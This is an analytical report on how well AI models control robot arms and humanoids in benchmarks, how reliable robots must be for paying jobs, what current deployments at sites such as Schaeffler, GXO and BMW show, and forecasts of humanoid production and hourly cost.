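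In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Astra much more freedom with the same type of arm. It had up to two hours per trial and a depth camera, and it could write and run its own programs as it worked. It succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight set-ups, six of which appear below. The researchers also built a faster version, in which the model sends several commands together and regains control if something unexpected happens.

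| Task | Successes | Average time and cost | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37 minutes, $16.62 | 5 of 5; 8 minutes, $3.82 |
| Building two block towers | 10 of 10 | 21 minutes, $9.92 | 5 of 5; 7 minutes, $2.82 |
| Turning six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 minutes, $21.07 | 5 of 5; 17 minutes, $7.52 |
| Throwing an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 minutes, $8.24 | 4 of 5; 4 minutes, $1.69 |
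| Folding a towel in sequence | 5 of 5 | 51 minutes, $24.14 | Not tested |
| Folding both ends of a towel at once | 3 of 5 | 21 minutes, $7.46 | Not tested |

These averages include only successful trials, and the samples are small. A robot with a true success rate of 55% would still succeed in five out of five trials about 5% of the time. The results are still remarkable for a model that had never practised the tasks. But the model is far from a useful speed, since Figure's specially trained robot folded four towels in a little over five minutes.

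Faster models would remove only part of the delay. In one 49-minute assembly run, reasoning took 68% of the time and robot movement 24%. Even with instant reasoning, the run would have lasted about 15 minutes.

Better control software can greatly improve a robot's performance without any change of model. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes an experiment by Robocurve, where most of Leet's team works. Robocurve's engineers let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for a new reply each time. On a task that required standing three bottles upright, successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The average AI cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Counting failed attempts, the cost per success fell from about $329 to $13, a factor of 26.

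Scores can therefore rise because of better models, better controls or both. Engineers can improve the controls within weeks, but they can remove each source of delay only once, so a rapid gain of this kind may not repeat.

### Where the models are strong and weak

Simulation allows many more trials. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 2,100 times on 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks and compared it with 40 published robot policies (models trained specifically to control robots). Astra completed 22.5% of its trials, ahead of 19.3% for the best policy and 6.9% for π0.5. Two other general models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, completed less than 2% with the same controls, so Astra's result is weak evidence about language models in general.

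Astra's lead also depended on which tasks the test included. When asked to arrange number tiles into the largest number, it succeeded 60% of the time, while no robot policy managed more than 5%. But it never inserted the tubes into their rack, which the best policy did 59% of the time, and it built the tower in 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best policy. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that a couple more tasks of the kind Astra did poorly on might have put another model first. Astra had also received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the robot policies had not. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robot arms, but stopped after it repeatedly made unsafe movements.

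The same split appeared in October in RoboColiseum, another simulated test. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading general models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised policy on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. The general models also relied heavily on feedback, and their average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes when the researchers stopped reporting how far each movement had missed its target.

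How much a general model can do depends partly on what engineers let it control. When Berman and colleagues had models command an arm directly in simulated kitchens, the models completed 0% to 5.5% of the tasks. Adding a cursor that reported the object and distance at any point in the image raised one model's success rate on ten of these tasks from 6% to 32%, which suggests the model had trouble judging where things were.

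A model can also write a program that controls the robot instead of choosing each movement itself. Several models wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, but none could make a humanoid stand up from the floor. Berman and colleagues also asked models to train a controller through trial and error. On simple problems such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did worse this way than by writing a program.

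General models can also leave the movement to a specialised policy. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026), a language model broke each instruction into short steps, passed them to π0.5 or to conventional grasping software, and checked the result. When asked to pick up a doll it could not see, the system looked under a box. On a simulated test that varies the objects, their positions and the goals, success rose from 12.8% for π0.5 alone to 53.3%, with no extra training. The system still needs a policy trained on robot data.

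### A humanoid that plays the piano but can't load the laundry

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested nine models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote programs to direct the robot, while separate software kept it balanced. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs, from which it could keep only its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

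OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded in all 40 scenes from four of the tasks: walking through a warehouse, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 scenes, or 35%.

Grasping was the main weakness. In 90 dishwasher trials, the nine models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong notes that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the models broke a dish at least once, even though they had been told it was fragile.

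Progress was still quick. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, scored 46.1 on this test, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 less than three months later. These scores include partial credit, but the share of credit that the models missed fell by almost half.

### How far the trend can be extended

If the record score kept doubling every 54 days, it would reach the maximum of 100% before the end of 2026. Its exponential growth must therefore end within weeks, even if robots keep improving as fast as before.

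The estimate also rests on a short period. The earliest model in the comparison came out on 9 July, so the records cover less than four months, or about two doublings. Argon's lead is small enough to be due to chance, and without Argon the records cover only 75 days, ending on 22 September. Several companies happened to release strong models in that time. If few strong models come out over the winter, the same underlying progress could look much slower.

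A curve that flattens as it nears 100% suits this kind of score better. One such curve assumes that the odds, the credit earned divided by the credit missed, double at a steady rate. Two doublings of the score in 108 days would take it from 12% to 48%. The odds would rise from 0.14 to 0.92, doubling about every 39 days. The table extends both curves from that point.

| Average score | If the score keeps doubling every 54 days | If the odds keep doubling every 39 days |
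|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 weeks | 4 months |
| 99% | 8 weeks | 9 months |
| 99.9% | 8 weeks | 13 months |

Both curves pass through the same two points, but they reach a score of 99.9% about 11 months apart. Four months of data is too little to tell which curve is more accurate. Even the slower curve reaches 99.9% in late 2027, so the ceiling alone is not a reason to reject estimates of one to two years.

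The limits of the robot's hardware are a better reason to expect slower progress. The arms' limited reach made the bottle task harder, and that task makes up a sixth of the score. Models that did the other five tasks perfectly but earned nothing for the bottles would average 83%. Smarter models might work around some hardware limits, as Robocurve's experiment with different controls suggests, but overcoming others may require a different arm or hand.

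Partial credit makes up most of the best scores, and a robot can earn it without finishing the task. A robot that always puts two of the three objects in the safe and then runs out of actions scores 50%, but someone would have to be nearby every time to put away the last object and close the lid.

Finally, Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test published on 28 November 2026, is closer to a real job than the six tabletop tasks are, because its tasks are whole workflows from real occupations, set in places such as cafés, shops and warehouses. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 separate steps when each began from a prepared starting point. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera, it completed 5 of 16 full workflows. None of the nine models completed a workflow when they had to use a simulated robot with a real body's limits.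 In a workflow, an early mistake can make every later step impossible, and a body restricts where the hands can go.

### What would be better to measure

Leet and colleagues borrowed their method from METR, but METR's measure for software avoids the ceiling. It tracks how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, before an AI system's success rate falls below a fixed level. A version for robots could record the longest physical task that a robot finishes 99% of the time. That length could grow from ten seconds to a minute, an hour and eventually a full shift, and it would mean much the same for a robot arm as for a humanoid.

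How fast progress looks depends heavily on the success rate a test requires. If a robot completes one-minute tasks 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it has a 55% chance of getting through an hour without a failure and a less than 1% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift. A test that required only 50% success would show much faster progress, but its results would be little help in estimating how often a person had to step in.

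The cost per finished task would be just as useful if it included failed attempts, human help and damage. Leet's cost per stage already includes the AI cost of failures, whereas Jia and colleagues average only over successes. Researchers could report this cost with the same controls every time, to show how quickly the models themselves were improving, and again with the best controls available, to show what a customer could get.

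## What a paying job demands of a robot

A robot with a failure rate that looks excellent in a lab can still fail on every shift of a paying job. At a South Carolina factory owned by the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Agility's Digit carries 25-pound baskets of parts from a stamping press to a conveyor. Each trip takes about a minute, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, so a robot could make about 480 trips in eight hours. If it succeeded 99% of the time, it would fail on about five of them.

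### Chains of steps

Tasks with many steps are harder. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and failures are independent, a task with $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time. To complete the task 99% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.99% of the steps, which means making a hundredth as many errors.

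A robot that can recover from its errors does far better. Suppose it detects each failed step and retries it once, again with a 99% chance of success. Both attempts at a step then fail only once in 10,000 times, so the whole chain succeeds about 99% of the time. The benefit shrinks quickly if the robot can retry only some of the failed steps.

| Failed steps the robot can retry once | Success per step | Success over 100 steps |
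|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| Half | 99.5% | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 99.9% | 90% |
| All | 99.99% | 99% |

A robot can't retry a step if it didn't notice the failure, or if the glass has already broken. A retry is also less likely to work when the cause of the failure remains. If a basket has a bent handle, the gripper will probably miss it twice. But failures that cluster like this make the 37% too pessimistic, because if a few bent baskets cause nearly all the failures, most runs won't include one.

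### Downtime

Factory operators also care about *availability*, the share of scheduled time in which a machine is fit to work. For a machine scheduled to run around the clock, 99% availability means about 88 hours of downtime a year, while 99.99% means about 53 minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, that averages about five minutes of downtime at 99% and three seconds at 99.99%.

Factories require the higher figure because their machines depend on one another. If a car line had 50 stations and stopped whenever any one of them stopped, 99% availability at each station would keep the line running only about 61% of the time. At 99.99%, it would run 99.5% of the time. A stock of parts between stations lets the next station keep working through a short stop, but not a long one, and it takes up floor space. A broken robot does less harm in a warehouse where ten others are also moving totes.

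The weekly faults in Figure's current fleet show how far humanoids are from 99.99% availability. A robot that works 20 hours a day and breaks down once a week can reach 99% if each repair takes about 85 minutes, but to reach 99.99%, each repair would have to take 50 seconds. The practical answer is to keep a spare robot that can walk over and take its place, although the customer then pays for a machine that is often idle.

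### Speed and human rescues

At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots had to keep pace with the production line. Each robot had to pick up three sheet-metal parts and place them on a fixture for other robots to weld. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* says the whole cycle had to take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, and each part had to be within five millimetres of its proper position. Figure also aimed for the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to work each shift without anyone pausing or resetting it. A ten-hour shift allows about 430 cycles, so a robot that only just met the accuracy target would make a loading error in about four of them.

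Figure published these as targets, without saying how often the robots met them. The 90,000 parts took about 30,000 cycles over 1,250 hours, an average of 150 seconds per cycle. Some of that time may have been spent on tests or waiting for the line, but the totals do not show that the robots could keep up an 84-second cycle all day.

How much a failure rate matters depends on how fast the robot works. Agility reported in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Digit had moved about 25,000 totes at Schaeffler with roughly 98% "operational accuracy", according to Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. Perhaps 500 totes therefore needed attention, though Digit may have corrected some of them itself. At one trip a minute, a 2% failure rate means a little over one failure an hour. If each takes five minutes to sort out, one person could look after ten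 robots at most, and probably fewer because some would fail at the same time.

Figure's package-sorting robots handled about 1,250 parcels an hour in May 2026. A robot that worked that fast and succeeded 98% of the time would fail 25 times an hour. If each failure took five minutes to fix, the failures would keep two people busy. The robot would have to succeed 99.9% of the time to need help as rarely as Digit.

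Teleoperation can make rescues much cheaper. If a remote operator could free a stuck Digit in one minute, one person could in principle look after 50 of them from anywhere with a good connection. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but Rivière and Denain report that many unusual situations required teleoperation. A remote operator also can't replace a broken motor and probably can't lift a robot that has fallen face down.

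The number of robots per helper is therefore more informative about jobs than the success rate is. *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Arnaud Robert, president of the humanoid maker Hexagon Robotics, similarly names cycle time and human intervention as the two measures his company cares about most.

### Charging and setting up

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey, while shifts last eight to twelve. The Digit at Schaeffler works two four-hour shifts with a break between them to recharge.

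Agility Robotics says in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* that its next model will run for 90 minutes and then charge in nine. This would raise the ratio of running to charging from 2:1 to 10:1, and the hours of work per day from 16 to nearly 22. Keeping ten workstations staffed around the clock would take 15 of the older robots but only 11 of the new ones, before allowing for faults. The new robot would still be charging 9% of the time, so a single Digit could not reach 99% availability.

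Someone also has to prepare each site. At Schaeffler, Agility's engineers mapped the area and configured the task, including where to pick up and put down the basket. The robot could not detect people nearby, so it worked behind a plexiglass barrier. Digit 5 is supposed to detect people and respond by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down, which would make many barriers unnecessary.

Employers pay about $500,000 to try Digit in their own operations, Sellers reports. An entry-level job at the Schaeffler factory pays $20 an hour, so the fee equals about 12.5 years of wages for one full-time worker. A trial makes financial sense only for a company that expects to use many robots later. After the trial, Agility charges $20,000 to $25,000 to deploy each robot, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026).

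Skills that carried over to new buildings would reduce this engineering, but somebody would still have to train the staff and connect the robot to the warehouse's computers.

### The deployment record

Most published figures come from the companies that made the robots, and these companies tend to report how much work the robots did but not how often people helped.

| Robot and site | Task | Record | Human help | Source of the figures | Milestone |
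|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW | Loading metal parts for welding | 2 robots, 11 months, over 90,000 parts | No figure | Maker | Pilot |
| Figure 03, Figure's headquarters | Sorting packages | 3 robots taking turns, over 200 hours, about 249,560 packages | No teleoperation, according to Figure | Maker | Demonstration |
| Digit, GXO | Moving totes | Since June 2024, over 100,000 totes | No figure | Maker | Narrow deployment |
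| Digit, Schaeffler | Carrying parts | About 25,000 totes, about 98% accuracy | Perhaps 500 cases | Maker | Narrow deployment |
| DYNA, Monster Laundry | Folding towels | 3 months, over 200,000 towels, 99% accepted | No figure | Maker | Narrow deployment |
| Vulcan, Amazon | Picking and storing goods | Over 99% reliability in such warehouse work | Calls a person when stuck | Interviews with roboticists | Narrow deployment |
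| Skild AI, Foxconn | Assembling server racks | Announced in March 2026, no results | No figure | Maker | Narrow deployment announced |
| Apollo 2, Mercedes-Benz | Putting brackets in trays | Reported in November 2026, 96% success | No figure | Developer of the AI model | Pilot |

Figure calls its work at BMW a full deployment, but Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) describes it as a pilot, which fits better. The 1,250 hours would fill 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot, so preparation probably took up much of the eleven months. Figure then retired the model, whose forearm had broken down more often than any other part. BMW evidently remains interested in humanoids, but it is now testing Hexagon's in Leipzig rather than ordering a fleet from Figure.

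Figure planned its May 2026 broadcast of robots sorting packages as an eight-hour test and kept going when the robots had no reported failures, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) reports that they eventually passed 200 hours. "Zero failures" seems to have meant that work never stopped. The roboticist Ayanna Howard noticed misplaced barcodes and a package knocked off the belt, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*.

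The broadcast is strong evidence of endurance, and the robots solved the battery problem by taking turns to charge. It was still a demonstration, because it took place at Figure's own headquarters with no customer deadline to meet. A real sorting centre must also handle parcels that are torn, wet, unlabelled or too heavy.

**Digit.** Digit has the longest record, at GXO's warehouse in Georgia. It moves totes from wheeled robots to a conveyor and stacks totes on the floor, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025). It passed 100,000 totes within about 17 months of starting in June 2024. Together, all the Digits at the site moved roughly 270 totes per weekday, a little over half a shift's work for one person. Agility still gave the figure as "more than 100,000" in October 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the pace has improved.

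After more than two years of experience with Digit, GXO agreed to put the robot in two more warehouses from early 2027, according to Agility Robotics (2026). A repeat order is better evidence than a first one because the customer knows how often the machine fails. But GXO runs more than 1,000 facilities, and only three would then have Digit. Schaeffler plans to use hundreds of humanoids by 2030, but it is also an investor in Agility.

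Crowe reports that Agility's robot Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, which is about 32 years of full-time work for one person. Agility's revenue in 2025 was $1.8 million, equal to a year's rent on only about 18 robots at the rate it plans to charge for Digit 5.

A laundry used DYNA's system to fold 200,000 towels in three months, which takes more than 90 an hour, day and night. If customers rejected 1% of the towels, the laundry had about 2,000 to fold again, or around 22 a day. In a separate test, DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, or about 35 an hour, with a 99.4% success rate and at about 60% of human speed. Either the robot folded towels much faster than napkins, or the laundry had several robots.

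Amazon's Vulcan arm works at close to human speed and calls a person when it cannot handle an item, which is rare. The roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put reliability in such warehouse work above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. An arm handling 300 items an hour would need help three times an hour at 99% reliability, but only about once every three hours at 99.9%.

Skild AI sells what it calls a general-purpose "brain" for industrial robots, which it says will cut the engineering needed to move a robot to a new process. If that worked on the Foxconn lines in Houston, where robots are to help assemble racks of Nvidia's AI servers, it would matter more than moving another million totes. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reports that the companies call this an early commercial deployment, but they gave no success rate, speed or number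 of robots. Nvidia is also an investor in Skild.

**Google DeepMind.** At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, the humanoid Apollo 2 moved loose metal brackets from bins to trays in the order each car needed. It worked on active production lines and filled gaps in the trays by itself, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The head of Apptronik, Apollo's maker, said the AI improved greatly in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when it moved into the factory.

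The significance of the 96% success rate depends on what DeepMind counted as a success. If it counted each bracket, a tray of ten would be complete only about 66% of the time. If it counted each finished tray, the robot's accuracy per bracket was far higher. Either result is impressive for so little extra training, but somebody still has to check the trays before they reach the line.

Digit's record, like Vulcan's, is weak evidence about multimodal foundation models. At Schaeffler, engineers specify the robot's work as a structured sequence, and Agility says it combines learned skills with traditional control methods. DYNA uses a broadly trained model, but its paying customers have it fold simple, uniform items. The Mercedes-Benz trial relied most clearly on a general model, but it was still a pilot in November 2026.

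### Where the robots shipped in 2026 went

According to IDC, robot makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as in the first half of 2025 and more than in all of that year. About 70% went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and performances, and to government centres that collect data for training robots. Sellers describes the other 30% or so as going into real work.

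IT之家's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026) puts the larger share at 69%, down from 83.8% in 2025. That leaves about 7,700 robots for everything else in six months, compared with about 3,000 in all of 2025. This fivefold increase in the annual rate is probably the best evidence here for expecting rapid change.

Not all of the 7,700 are at work. IDC's remainder includes small, cheap humanoids that families buy as companions or to teach children, as well as robots in factories, shops and tourist sites that are still finding out what the machines can do. Counterpoint Research reports groups of the G2, a humanoid from the Chinese company Agibot, on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Those look more like working robots, though how often they need help can't be judged from the number of machines on a line.

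Other counts differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports 19,100 shipments for the same six months, with more than 70% going to "industrial and commercial applications". That is close to the reverse of IDC's split, perhaps because a robot that performs at a trade fair or records training data can count as a commercial application. Analysts disagree even about Unitree, a publicly traded company. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) cites IDC's estimate of roughly 5,000 Unitree shipments, while Counterpoint counts more than 7,000.

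Ekonomim's *Endüstriyel robotlara yoğun talep* reports that the International Federation of Robotics put the number of humanoids sold in 2025 at about 7,000, counting only those for industrial and professional use. The federation's general secretary said in the same article that many of them were not yet doing productive work because companies and research institutes were using them to gather training data. A McKinsey consultant told the Wall Street Journal that only around 200 humanoids were working in factories. That estimate is older than IDC's latest count and covers only factories, but the gap is wide enough to show that shipments are a poor measure of robots at work.

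### From one task to a whole job

Customers already pay for robots to do narrow jobs day after day, such as moving totes, carrying parts and folding towels, and GXO has ordered more robots after a long trial. These jobs suit robots because the objects vary little, mistakes usually do little harm, and engineers can arrange the area around the machine. These successes are weak evidence that robots could do work such as looking after a patient, where the task changes constantly and some errors are serious.

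None of these robots has clearly replaced a whole job. Digit comes closest at Schaeffler, where it carries baskets that a worker used to carry. The company promoted that worker to a supervisory post. If the job was almost entirely carrying baskets, Digit took over nearly all of it, except when something went wrong with a tote. Manufacturers have spent more than a century dividing work into such narrow jobs, so a robot may need much less general ability to displace a factory worker than to displace a hotel cleaner.

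Robert argues that humanoids will have to do more than one task to be worth using, since a fixed machine can usually do a single task faster. Hexagon and Schaeffler's plan could eventually reach 1,000 robots, and Robert wants the robots to move between factories and tasks as demand shifts, such as carrying boxes or inspecting parts. A fleet that did this for a year, with published figures for human interventions, would be much better evidence that robots can replace whole jobs than any of the records so far.

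## How many robots could be built, and what an hour of their work would cost

If developers created an AI model that let robots do most of the manual work people do, they could copy it to every suitable machine within days, but somebody would still have to build the machines. The world built only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière, whose April 2026 report for Epoch AI estimates how fast annual production could grow.

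### Epoch AI's estimate

Humanoid output had been doubling every six months, and extending that trend gives about 75 million robots in 2031. Denain and Rivière give this projection little weight, because small numbers are easy to double and most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or publicity. They instead assume that output doubles every nine months, which would bring it to about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

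Production has roughly kept to that path. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipments between July and September 2026, or about 64,000 a year, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). From there, output would have to double every ten months to reach 200,000 on time. But most of the recent increase came from robots that serve or guide visitors in places such as theme parks and shops. Counterpoint says factory and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

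In Epoch's scenario, robots become so useful at the end of 2027 that demand surges. Denain and Rivière looked mainly to wars for examples of how manufacturers respond. American output of fighter planes multiplied by 1.25 each year before the Second World War, then by 2.8 each year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Robot output that doubles every nine months multiplies by about 2.5 each year, and a similar surge would raise that to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years at those rates, output would rise from 200,000 robots a year to roughly 10 to 30 million.

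Wars are an imperfect guide because a government at war can order car companies to make tanks, and no robot maker has that power. But a robot that could replace a worker might attract more investment than any of those weapons did. Denain and Rivière therefore also worked out what factories and parts would allow, and got a lower figure.

A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. In those Western countries, converting a car plant is quicker than building a new one. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

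That floor-space figure is less reliable than it looks because it is based on a production target. Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory was meant to make 10,000 robots a year but was making only 150 to 500. Even after Denain and Rivière cut the target by 40% to be cautious, it was 12 to 40 times the factory's output. Car plants provide better support for the figure, since they make about as many vehicles per square foot.

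The supply of *reducers*, the gears between a motor and a joint, limits humanoid production the most. A small electric motor spins fast with little turning force, and a reducer lowers the speed and increases the force so that the motor can lift a heavy leg. The humanoid in Epoch's parts list has six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. Dividing annual production by the number needed per robot also gives the limit for each of the other parts.

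| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply allows |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers (for joints such as elbows) | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (for wrists and fingers) | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors, precise position sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

These ceilings assume that humanoid makers get the entire supply of every part. Cameras and batteries are so plentiful that they hardly limit production. Dexterous hands would lower the ceilings, because a robot with many finger joints could need three times as many reducers.

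Suppliers can expand because making reducers requires precise machining but not the clean rooms of a chip factory. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, in line with existing plans, and think a surge in demand could raise it by 10 to 30 times. *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (Global Times, 2026) reports a newer forecast that Chinese shipments of strain wave reducers for robots will rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030. Epoch's figures imply 12 of these reducers per humanoid, so the 2030 shipments would be enough for about 1.7 million humanoids if no other robots used them.

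Some companies are growing much faster. One Shanghai firm sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and expected to ship more than a million in 2026, according to Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026). The research firm TrendForce (2026) reports that the robot maker Agibot took about a year to go from 1,000 robots to 5,000, then three months to reach 10,000.

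Considering both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer output grows aggressively and the new factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands. These are annual production rates at the end of 2030, so the number of robots in existence would depend on how quickly output rose. If output grew by a steady percentage from 200,000 a year, makers would build 2 to 3 million robots over the three years to reach the clearly achievable rate, or 4.5 to 7.5 million to reach the plausible one.

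Analysts who don't assume a surge expect far fewer robots. IDC (2026) forecasts a little over 510,000 shipments in 2030, about as many as today's supply of reducers would allow.

American employers may have to rely on a much smaller supply of humanoid robots than the world total. Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode, and the United States has blocked new imports of foreign-made humanoids on security grounds, according to Key4biz's *JPMorgan, robot umanoidi il costo scende sotto i 10 dollari all'ora*. The bank J.P. Morgan expects US production of 300,000 to 400,000 a year by 2030, according to Reuters' *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps* (2026). That is less than half of what Tesla alone would make at its planned 20,000 a week.

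### Could car factories make a billion?

In January 2025, Benjamin Todd estimated in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that converted car factories could be making about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. This is at least a hundred times Epoch's figure. He calculated it by weight. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg, and a robot weighs about 80 kg. If the factories were half as efficient at making robots, they could make about 840 million a year, which he rounded up.

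Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to manufacture. Using floor space instead, Epoch puts output at about 0.1 cars or 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. At those rates, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's weight-based total.

Parts are another problem. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times current production. Todd acknowledged that some other input might become the bottleneck and asked readers who knew about manufacturing for help. One replied that parts shortages hold up production far more often than the factory does. The reader added that every robot would need careful calibration, and expected the move from lab to mass production to take 20 years.

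Epoch's estimate also covers a shorter period, ending three years after demand surges, whereas Todd allows up to five. If output kept growing 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year from Epoch's plausible range, it would reach about 60 to 300 million robots by the end of 2032. But growth that fast gets much harder once an industry uses a large share of the world's gears, motors and factory workers.

Todd also describes a slower path, in which car factories turn out to be unsuitable and production only doubles every year. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion would then take 17 years, which is within Lee's range of 10 to 20 years for going from a prototype to this scale. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make growth 2 to 10 times faster than it has been in the past, which would shorten the 17 years to between two and nine.

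### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière deliberately assume that ordinary people run the factories, leaving out AI-run factories and robots that build other robots. Both are central to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), in which the research group Forethought argues that AI could eventually make physical production grow extremely fast.

The process would start with an AI system observing human workers through devices such as phones, advising each of them in real time and reorganising whole factories. Forethought estimates that individual workers would produce about twice as much and better-run organisations three times as much. Office workers who moved to manual jobs could double output again, bringing the total increase to about tenfold. These are rough guesses, and the most productive firms may owe part of their lead to better machinery, which advice alone can't provide. But a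 tenfold increase in reducer output would be enough for 5 million humanoids a year, so AI management might be one way to reach Epoch's higher range.

In the next stage, robots and automated factories would make more robots and factories. American factories produce about half the value of their own buildings and equipment each year, so they would need roughly two years to reproduce themselves. Forethought expects AI management to shorten this and tentatively puts the first doubling of robot numbers at about a year, although its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". Growth would then speed up, because robots would get cheaper to make as their numbers rose. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in robot numbers.

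Going from 10 million robots to a billion takes between six and seven doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take nearly seven years. If the doubling time started at one year but halved after every three doublings, it would take less than five years. With the same speedup but a starting doubling time of two years, it would take about nine.

Even one doubling a year is slower than Epoch's wartime rates, at which output doubles every five to seven months. A small industry can grow that quickly by taking workers, steel and machine tools from the rest of the economy, but one that makes up much of the economy has to produce them itself. Robots that build robots would therefore matter less before 2030 than afterwards, when there would be enough of them to do a large share of the work.

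One reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that the factories would still need energy and raw materials, whose prices would rise sharply as demand grew. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that developing better hands, touch sensors and artificial muscles requires physical experiments. AI could suggest where to place the sensors in a robot's skin, but simulation can't fully replace testing the skin through a month of hard use. The article predicts that AI will reduce the number of such trials but that some will still be needed.

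A reader of that article argued, much as Patel had, that capable AI could control existing robots the way people already do remotely. But NEO was slow even when a person controlled it, so better hardware would still matter.

### The cost of an hour's work

Demand on this scale would depend on robots being cheaper than people. A simple calculation, with illustrative inputs, helps show when they would be.

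A $30,000 robot that lasts three years and works 5,000 hours a year, or about 14 hours a day, costs $2 an hour. If one person paid $30 an hour supervises ten robots, that adds $3, for a total of $5. If the robot works at a third of human speed, it needs three hours to do what a person does in one, so an hour's worth of human output costs $15. In symbols:

$$C = \frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{P}{L H} + \frac{w}{n}\right)$$

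$C$ is the cost of having a robot do what a person does in an hour. The robot's price is $P$, its life in years is $L$, the hours it works each year are $H$, and its speed as a fraction of a person's is $s$. A supervisor earns $w$ an hour and looks after $n$ robots. The table shows how $C$ changes when one input is varied at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of a robot-hour | Cost of a human hour's output |
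|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $15 |
| Robot works at human speed | $5.00 | $5 |
| One supervisor for 50 robots | $2.60 | $8 |
| Price of $10,000 | $3.67 | $11 |
| One shift a day (2,000 hours a year) | $8.00 | $24 |
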